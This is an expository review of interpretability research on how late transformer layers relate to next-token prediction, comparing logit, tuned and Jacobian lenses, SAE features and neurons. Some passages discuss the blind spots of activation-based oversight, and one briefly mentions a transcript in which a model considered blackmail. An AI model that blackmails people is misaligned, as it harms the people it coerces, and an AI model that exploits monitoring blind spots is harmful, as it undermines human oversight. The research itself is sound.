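*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal for a feature at one position into three parts. *Direct learning* comes from the loss on the next token. *Pre-caching* comes from later losses that reach the feature through attention. *Circuit sharing* occurs because the same weights process every position, so something the model learns because it helps at one position may appear at others. For a final state, the pre-caching part is zero because no later position reads that state. Any information there that doesn't help predict the next token must come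 from shared weights or be left over from lower layers.

One test of this division used a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others matter only later. Linear probes read the relevant squares better than the irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. For irrelevant squares, the contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed positively. This explains how a model can represent the whole board but some squares less reliably, especially near the output.

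### Predicting tokens further ahead

Natural language has no known list of hidden states to look for, so researchers test whether one activation vector predicts later tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York", and the question is whether the activations at "in" already predict "York".

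The best method copied one vector from one run of the model into a second run, whose prompt had been trained to bring out information about later tokens. With vectors from some middle layers, this method predicted the model's later tokens with over 48% accuracy. A table of the most common token to follow each token reached 20% for the token after next. The method's accuracy peaked around layer 14, not near the output.

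These numbers overstate how far ahead GPT-J predicts. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the second run also received the tokens between the copied vector and the target. For example, it already had "New" when predicting "York". The word-pair table also had the preceding token, but none of GPT-J's other knowledge of language, so it is a weak baseline.

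Accuracy in predicting the token after next also rose with the model's confidence in its next token. It was 26% when that confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was at least 90%. Some of the apparent information about later tokens may therefore follow from a confident next-token prediction.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for this kind of result. Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something at one position because a later position will need it. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. To distinguish the two, the paper uses *myopic training*, which blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier positions. A model trained this way can still read earlier activations but can't learn to prepare them for later use.

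Their experiments found little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2 and more in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues found a large effect in even smaller models trained on TinyStories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Basic grammatical features, such as parts of speech, were about as readable with myopic training as without it, so the models probably needed pre-caching for something more complex than syntax.

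In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed SAE features one at a time and compared how much each removal affected the next prediction and later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions further on, and checked which features it used. Features that mainly affected later predictions tended to contribute less to this map than features that mainly affected the next token. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for why future tokens can be read from a single state, though the result is a correlation across features in one model.

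How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation on a prompt into short codes and measured how much information the codes carried about the tokens it then generated. With artificial grammars, the codes mostly carried information about the next few tokens. When models had to find a path through a graph, the codes stayed informative about much later tokens. The codes covered every layer except the last, which can influence later tokens only through the token the model outputs.

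## What can the logit lens and its successors tell us about late layers?

Much of the evidence that late layers hold output words comes from "lenses", which turn a model's activations into a ranked list of tokens. A lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to the residual stream at some layer, as if that layer were the last. The list is easy to read, but it can only contain tokens, whatever the activations represent.

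The three main lenses differ in what they do to the residual stream *h*_ℓ, taken after layer ℓ at one token position, before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix *W*. All three apply the model's final normalisation, written "norm" here.

| Lens | What *W* receives | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | norm(*h*_ℓ) | There is no map |
| Tuned lens | norm(*A*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ) | Training to match the model's final output |
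| Jacobian lens | norm(*J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ) | The average effect of layer ℓ on the final layer |

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the first of these in *interpreting GPT* (2020):

LogitLens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*_ℓ))

The final residual stream is the hidden state *h*_ℓ at layer ℓ plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*), so it shows what the model would output if it stopped at layer ℓ.

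In one test, nostalgebraist gave a 48-layer GPT-2 part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" in some layers and a comma in the final layer. The next word in the abstract is "billion", so the late layers were converging on the model's incorrect output.

The logit lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same function, but the lens would then return nonsense. *interpreting GPT* suggests that the lens works because residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave its input mostly unchanged, and because weight decay favours many small updates over a few large ones.

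The lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, they compared the lens's average probability for each token with the model's own average. The KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the same comparison between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model gave 0.0068 bits.

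### The tuned lens

To correct this, Belrose and colleagues fitted a matrix *A*_ℓ and a constant vector *b*_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* norm(*A*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ))

The matrix translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector stands in for the average of the updates from the skipped layers. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output, while the model stays fixed. The training target is the model's full output distribution rather than the correct next token, so training doesn't push the lens to find information that would make it a better predictor than the model.

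The result was much less biased and predicted the final output better at every depth. That is also what its training rewards.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026. It measures what a small change at layer ℓ does to the final layer:

*J*_ℓ = average over prompts, *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t* of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

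J-lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ))

Computing *J*_ℓ takes four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. For a position *t*, compute how much each entry of the final residual stream, at *t* and at every later position *t*′, changes per unit change in each entry of *h*_ℓ,*t*. Each pair of positions gives one matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
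3. Average these matrices over positions.
4. Repeat for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining, and average again.

Averaging over prompts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from the effects of any one context. Including later positions lets the lens detect a concept that the model may mention several words later.

A two-dimensional example shows how the matrix *J* can change the ranking. Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "been", and a middle layer holds the state *h* = (0, 1). The logit lens ranks "been" first. If later layers usually add twice the second entry to the first, *J* has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Then *Jh* is (2, 1), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

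Something similar happens in a real model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, gives the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows tokens such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers displayed, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replace it.

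### Why the lenses agree near the output

If *J*_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens formula becomes the logit lens formula. Near the output, *J*_ℓ approaches the identity because of the residual connections. The final residual stream at the same position is *h*_ℓ + *F*(*h*_ℓ), where *F* is everything the remaining layers add. The Jacobian of this sum is the identity plus the Jacobian of *F*, which is small when few layers are left because *F* then depends only weakly on *h*_ℓ.

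At the last layer, the match is exact. The Jacobian is the identity for *t*′ = *t* and zero for every later position, because the final residual stream at *t* doesn't affect later positions. The average is therefore a multiple of the identity, and the final normalisation removes the scale factor.

Gurnee and colleagues measured this convergence in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the final few layers, the three lenses assign nearly parallel directions to each token and almost always rank the same token first, which is the model's predicted next token. Barez and colleagues therefore describe J-lens readings from later layers as uninformative.

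Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found a related pattern in the individual Jacobians. They compared the Jacobians' squared sizes to see which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. In later layers, the effect of a position on its own next token is especially prominent. The formula still averages over all later tokens, but in these layers a position has little effect on tokens beyond the next one.

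### What the instrument guarantees

A lens built from the output vocabulary can only turn a vector into a ranked list of output tokens, even when the vector is random numbers. The method therefore partly guarantees that researchers will find output words in late layers.

At the final layer, the logit lens always agrees with the model's output, because there the lens is the model's own last step. One layer earlier, agreement depends on how much the last layer changes the logits. If "cup" leads "mug" by 3 before the last layer, and that layer reduces the lead by 0.5, the lens and the output both rank "cup" above "mug". Agreement between a late lens reading and the output therefore measures how little the remaining layers change the ranking, but not what else the residual stream holds.

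Like the final logits, the full list of scores can preserve information that we miss when we look only at the top few tokens. For example, a feature for snow might add 0.2 to the scores of several hundred tokens without putting any of them in the top ten.

Late lens readings are good evidence that some of the layer's content is aligned with the output, but not that the labels determine it. At "175", the lens reading matched the output rather than the text. A short list of top tokens also can't show that the whole layer is redundant for oversight.

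The method does leave open which tokens appear. Nothing in the J-lens formula forces "spiders" to the top when the model is about to say something else. When a token like that does rank at the top, it carries information the output doesn't show directly. Such readings mostly come from before the last few layers.

### How the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens often misses words for the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a question that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after working out that the question is about Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments in the earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" sometimes ranked below predictions of the answer.

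The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so any hint of the answer in an early layer helps it, even if the model has not yet computed that answer. If the lens gives "red" at an early layer, the answer can be predicted from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily represent it.

Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on two of them. In those two sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a position where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so predicting that token revealed nothing useful about the concept.

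Scoring the lenses on how well they predicted the model's next token reversed their order. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So a good score on next-token prediction is a poor reason to trust a lens to describe what a layer contains.

Gurnee and colleagues say the difference arises because the J-lens measures causes while the tuned lens learns correlations. The contrast is less sharp when a layer's activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian then equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the average present and future final state.

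Suppose the activation is a single number *h* and the later layers compute *h*³. The derivative is 3*h*². If *h* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is 3, and the best-fitting line also has slope 3. But if *h* is only ever 1 or −1, then *h*³ equals *h*, so the best-fitting line has slope 1 while the average derivative is still 3. They differ because the line is fitted only to the pairs of input and output that occur, while the derivative measures how the output would change if *h* changed slightly.

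Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the two kinds of map can differ. The J-lens also covers later tokens and has no constant term, either of which could account for some of its advantage. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from treating the later layers as linear and the error from treating the activations as Gaussian both shrank towards the output, so the J-lens approximates the rest of the network best in the last layers.

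### One state, different words

Lens readings do not simply describe the activations, since different lenses give very different readings of the same state in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B as it predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. In the early layers, the logit lens mostly showed tokens from outside the thousand most common.

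Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them, and that the logit lens can't decode early layers. They checked that the tuned lens didn't give common tokens too much probability on average. When they retrained it with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers.

Neither check tests whether the early guess depends on the input. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector *b*_ℓ, which is the same for every input, while its matrix did almost nothing. A lens that always returned the average frequency of each token would pass Gupta and colleagues' first check perfectly. If Pythia's lens works the same way, the frequent words may come from the lens rather than from the model's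 activations.

Gupta and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They copied activations from a prompt about the sentiment of a text into a multiple-choice question, at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a late one. In three of four models, this switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed the valid answers filling the top ranks.

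Even two J-lenses can give different results if researchers fit them on different text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one lens on English and another on Chinese, and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" from layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London.

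In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top tokens for 100% of prompts at the earliest layer tested and 64% at the latest. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10%. This weakens the common inference that English words in a lens reading of a Chinese prompt show that the model is working in English.

### From tokens to shared features

The words "London" and its Chinese equivalent have different rows in the unembedding matrix, but the rows may have a lot in common. Sparse Readout Prism, the method that gives the paper its name, looks for this shared structure by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves. It writes the row of each token *v* as

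*w*_v = *μ* + Σᵢ *z*_v,i *d*ᵢ + *r*_v

Here *μ* is the average row, the *d*ᵢ are directions shared across the vocabulary, *z*_v,i says how much of direction *i* token *v* uses, and *r*_v is whatever remains. If *h̃* is the vector that a lens passes to *W*, the difference between the scores of tokens A and B is

Σᵢ (*z*_A,i − *z*_B,i)(*d*ᵢ · *h̃*) + (*r*_A − *r*_B) · *h̃*

so each direction gets a definite share of the difference.

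He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The shared features accounted for +20.43 of this and the remainder for −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features related to software defects. The token "bug" has only one row, so its score alone can't distinguish a software bug from an insect, but the feature contributions can. Using eight features per meaning, He and colleagues identified the intended sense of ambiguous words in new sentences with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when they chose the features using shuffled labels.

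The method also explains some of the disagreement between lenses. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens for 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top scores for 75%. In one such case, the top tokens were "London" and its Chinese equivalent.

This makes a late reading more informative than a bare token, but the reading is still circular because the features come from the rows of the output head, which aligns them with the output by construction. The decomposition is also approximate. Across six models, the features alone gave the right sign and came within 50% of the true score difference in 72% to 81% of tests.

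### Swapping one word for another

Interventions can test whether a lens has found something the model uses. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a large effect on the model's output too.

Gurnee and colleagues went further by swapping one concept for another. Each token has a J-lens direction, given by its row of *WJ*_ℓ. They measured how much of two tokens' directions an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the first entry of an activation is the amount of "soccer" and the second is the amount of "rugby", the swap turns (3, 0.5, 7) into (0.5, 3, 7).

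Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that wasn't among its ten most likely outputs. The new item was then among the top five in 88% of trials.

The researchers then split a separately measured direction for each concept into a part made from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swaps using the J-lens part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps using the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the J-lens directions in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

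This is strong evidence that the J-lens directions control what the model reports. But part of the result follows from the method, as the paper acknowledges, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. This problem is worst near the output. At the final layer, the J-lens directions are the rows of *W*. If the rows for "soccer" and "rugby" are equally long, swapping their amounts exactly exchanges the two logits, so a successful swap only confirms the arithmetic.

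Experiments that swap words the model never says are more convincing. In *J-Space*, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" could change answers about the country's capital, language or continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The method can't reliably control an answer, but it shows that the directions are clearly involved in reasoning as well as in naming.

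When Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of Spanish was swapped for that of French, and it was asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the same passage in Spanish when asked, so some of the model's knowledge doesn't pass through the swapped representations.

### What the J-lens leaves out

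The J-lens has one direction per token, so a concept without a single-token name is hard to see. In one transcript where the model was considering blackmail, the lens showed "black". Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for a whole word by averaging activations at the end of passages that lead up to it. This "template lens" showed "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

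As with "snow" and "wolf" in the husky example, a list of words also doesn't show which concept led to which.

Most of the activation lies outside the part that the J-lens makes readable. In the layers where the method works best, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. Much of the rest seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping. An overseer who reads only the J-lens is ignoring most of what varies in the layer, although variance doesn't measure importance, as the 6% to 7% in the swap experiment shows.

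An independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the main findings using Jacobians from only 25 prompts. On some prompts, however, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The replication also showed that the J-lens's output depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences. A model without such tokens could represent the same thing, but the lens would have no single token for it.

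In a test on GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The J-lens also did badly at next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5, so this alone isn't a failed replication. But it also did worse than the logit lens on tokens further ahead, where its averaging over later positions should have helped. These models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may be weak evidence about larger models. Still, the J-lens's advantage can't be assumed for a model on which nobody has checked it.

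## At what depth do a language model's features become tied to the next token?

At every position, a language model starts from the token it just read and ends with a prediction of the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) tracks this change by placing each layer's state on a line from the input token's embedding (0) to the next token's embedding (1). In its example, the states in layers 0 to 6 decode to the input token, and those in layers 21 to 26 decode to the next token.

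This does not show how abruptly the change happens or what the layers in between contain. An overseer needs to know both to choose which layers to read.

### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, maps this transition in the most detail. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed the similarity between each pair of tokens' lens directions. They then compared these similarity tables between layers with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

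The layers fell into three blocks, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The team calls the regions "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". Four other measures changed at about the same depths:

| Measure | Before about 38% | From 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's predicted next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
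| How sharply the lens's scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to describe the lens directions | Small | Large | Rises again |

The third measure distinguishes lasting ideas from next-token predictions. A paragraph's topic can stay at the top of the readout for many positions, while the predicted next token usually changes at each one.

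The boundaries are approximate. The analysis used 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart, and Gurnee and colleagues note that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual.

### Thinking about fruit while copying a sentence

In one experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token inside "crookedly". The top tokens at intermediate layers included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly", the rest of the word, replaced these as the top token.

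A second prompt asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. As depth increased, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", then again switched to the next token. Concepts like the fruit and the numbers almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt didn't ask for them, so they came from the instructions.

Someone reading only the last layers would have seen "edly", which the output shows anyway. "Orange" may still have been in the activations, since a stronger signal for "edly" could have pushed it down the list.

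### How much of this comes from the lens?

Gurnee and colleagues caution that the boundaries might be artifacts of the lens, since all of these measures depend on it. They worry most about the early region. The lens may show nothing meaningful there because there is nothing to read, or because it works badly so far from the output.

They therefore ran a test without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. Let *h*_A and *h*_B be a layer's states for the two unmixed countries. The position of the mixed state *h* between them is

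(*h* − *h*_B) · (*h*_A − *h*_B) / ‖*h*_A − *h*_B‖²

The measure is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers it was roughly proportional to the mixture, so an input of 60% France (A) and 40% Japan (B) would give about 0.6. From around 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them, as if the input contained only one country.

This is good evidence that something changes at 38%, but not that there is a boundary at 92%, because the switch stayed about equally sharp in all later layers. The late boundary is also partly an artifact of the lens. At the last layer, the lens matches the model's own output step, so all four measures must end at the output's values. They can only show how long before the end the change begins.

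*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a broad split between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, even with a lens fitted on a single prompt. The pattern with 100 prompts looked much like the one with 1,000. The split is therefore unlikely to be noise from fitting the lens on too little text, but it could still reflect a bias in the method, which more text would not remove.

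Other researchers have started to apply the two percentages to other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages lens readings over layers 24 to 58 of a model with 63 lens layers, which is the range from 38% to 92%. Fixing the range in advance prevents the researchers from picking layers that suit their results, but it assumes that the boundaries carry over from Sonnet 4.5.

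### Features that detect tokens and features that promote them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure what a feature does to the model's actual output. They score each SAE feature in three steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and keep the top 20 tokens.
2. Collect 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly, and find the token in each where it is most active. The *input score* is the share of these tokens that appear in the list.
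3. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. The *output score* is the resulting increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability for the highest-ranked token from the list.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has a list of forms of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it heavily, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

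The team scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of both models, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the opposite pattern. Both scores were low in the layers between, which could mean that those features represent ideas that match neither the token just read nor the next one. But the scores would also be low if the logit lens gave those features the wrong tokens.

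Output scores measure effects on the next token, so they are well suited to locating this change. They also show that depth alone doesn't make a feature output-aligned. To test steering, the researchers amplified features and counted how often tokens from each feature's list appeared in the generated text. The average was about 0.8 per text for features from roughly the last 40% of layers, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with high output scores.

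This count favours the filter because it uses the same list of tokens as the output score. AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, is a fairer test. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the AxBench result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The filter therefore helped more near the middle of the model, where fewer features act directly on the next token. The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the filtered results with AxBench's own lower results for SAEs, 0.19 and 0.14. Prompting the model for the concept scored about 1.07.

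### Are late features more "semantic" or less?

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, seem to contradict this account. They find that "semantic" features in Gemma 2 are common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle, where the Jacobian lens detects abstract concepts.

The disagreement comes from the definition of "semantic". Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its direction points to a tight cluster of tokens. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. A feature for "http", "HTTP" and "https" easily meets this definition, but a feature for the topic of a paragraph might not, even though most people would call it more semantic.

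Liu and Deng measure how closely features are tied to particular tokens, but early features can be tied to the token the model has just read rather than the next one. They compare the direction each SAE feature reads from the residual stream with the embeddings of input tokens, and the direction it writes to the stream with the rows of the unembedding matrix. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a feature that recognises "primary" can look as if it predicts "primary".

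Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices for input and output tokens, so its features can be compared with each. A very high share of features pass the input test in the first layers, and almost none do after the first third of the model. Almost none pass the output test at first, but the share rises steadily to over 50% at the final layer. The low output scores in Gemma's early layers suggest that its early token-like features mostly recognise input too.

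The percentages depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, but the rise and fall across layers changed little when they used different ones. They also removed token-like features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar size.

Their results therefore fit well with the other evidence. They also show that the tie to the next token can develop gradually, since Llama's climb is steady, with no sudden switch at 92%.

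### Why researchers often avoid the last layer

If the last layers specialise in the next token, they should be less useful for other purposes. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's activations on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

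Picking the best of many layers after seeing their scores gives the middle layers a small advantage from luck. But the same pattern appeared in several kinds of model, including Llama 3 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. It also appeared in BERT, which learns to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. The last layer may therefore specialise in whatever task the model was trained to do. As with probes, a lower score doesn't mean the information is gone.

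In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a layer for their SAEs that was late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for next-token prediction. They chose the layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and related models, and layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, about three quarters of the way through.

Their evidence against the last layer is thin. They report that early SAEs trained on the last layer of GPT-2 Small gave qualitatively worse results. In the last two layers, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than in the layers just before, but replacing the activations with these reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more. This is probably because errors there reach the output head with few or no layers left to correct them.

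The best layer also depends on the purpose. In GPT-2 Small, simple token patterns described features better in earlier layers. In later layers, single features matched known properties such as sentiment or language more closely, and removing a feature affected fewer tokens.

Gao and colleagues also noticed a change at the last layer of GPT-2 Small that is unrelated to vocabulary. In most layers, the residual stream at the first position is more than ten times as long as at other positions, but at the last layer it returns to a more normal length. They suggest that the extra length helps later positions direct their attention, and that the model then removes it to predict the token that follows the first position. This makes sense, because no later position can read the final state.

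### Neurons that raise and lower tokens

Individual neurons give another estimate of where the change happens. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix approximates the neuron's direct effect on every logit.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorts neurons by their effect on the output logits. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the logits of a few related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely changes the rest. A *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the logits of a few related tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random initializations, prediction neurons became more common past the middle layers, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them in the final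 layers.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found much the same in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaked around 85% of the way through the model and fell in the last few layers, where suppression neurons were most common. Lad and colleagues describe these as the last two of four stages of processing, but warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that more than one stage can happen at once.

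*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) repeated these counts in looped models, which run one block of layers several times before a final block. It reports that in most of them, the prediction and suppression neurons were in the final block, which runs only once. This suggests that choosing tokens is a separate last step, though one model, Ouro, also had such neurons in its repeated block.

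Suppression neurons are easy to misread because their activity can predict the same tokens that they make less likely. One such neuron has a direction that is aligned with the output and lowers the logits of years, but it is far more active when the next token is a year, such as "1970". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that it activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and tempers the prediction neurons that favour one.

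Lad and colleagues found further signs that neurons act together when they trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons, but probes that combined several neurons did better.

### Features that are active on many tokens

Most SAE features are active on only a small share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied the exceptions in Gemma 2 2B, mainly features active on more than 10% of tokens. In early layers, many of these dense features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph. In middle layers, some seem to follow the current topic. The number of dense features rises in the last two of the model's 26 layers, where many help control the output.

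The team also compared the directions covered by the densest features in different layers. Those in layers 0 to 4 were similar to one another, as were those in layers 10 to 22, but those in the last few layers differed clearly from both groups. This comparison doesn't use the vocabulary, so a lens can't have produced the late boundary, but it does depend on SAEs trained separately for each layer.

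Some late features promote or suppress tokens by their first letter. For 114 features at the last layer, at least 90 of the top 100 tokens began with the same character. Of these features, 21 were dense, a fifth of the dense features in that layer. One acts on tokens beginning with R, whatever they mean. Such features affect the next token without identifying a particular word. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, so the rest may do something else.

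### Where "near the output" begins

The estimates differ because they measure different changes:

| What changes | Models | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neurons become common | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | From 50%, with a peak near 85% |
| SAE features start to promote their own top tokens | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | From 66% |
| Jacobian lens readings switch to the next token | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From 92% |
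| Dense SAE features become more numerous | Gemma 2 2B | Last 2 of 26 layers |
| Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Last few layers |

From about halfway to two thirds of the way through the model, a growing number of features push it towards particular next tokens. But other content remains easy to read at these depths. In Sonnet 4.5, ideas that the model isn't about to write stay near the top of the lens's list until about 92% of the way through. So the claim that a layer mostly reflects the next token is reasonable only for roughly the last tenth of the model, or about three layers out of 32. The layer that Gao and colleagues chose in GPT-4, at 83%, is earlier than that.

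The last tenth is an estimate for ordinary transformers, and the fraction varies between models. Most of the models in the table are small and old, and the evidence from Sonnet 4.5 depends on one lens. The agreement between that lens and the dense features of Gemma 2 2B is encouraging, since the two methods have little in common.

### Late features that don't favour a token

Even in the last layer, some features affect the output without promoting any particular token. For example, Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, which increase the norm of the residual stream so that the final normalisation shrinks all the logits.

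They took one of the strongest of these neurons and capped its activity at its average. The model's loss fell slightly on tokens it had predicted correctly, but rose sharply on some where it had given a wrong token a high probability, so the neuron seems to work as a hedge. In one passage, GPT-2 wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron limited the resulting loss.

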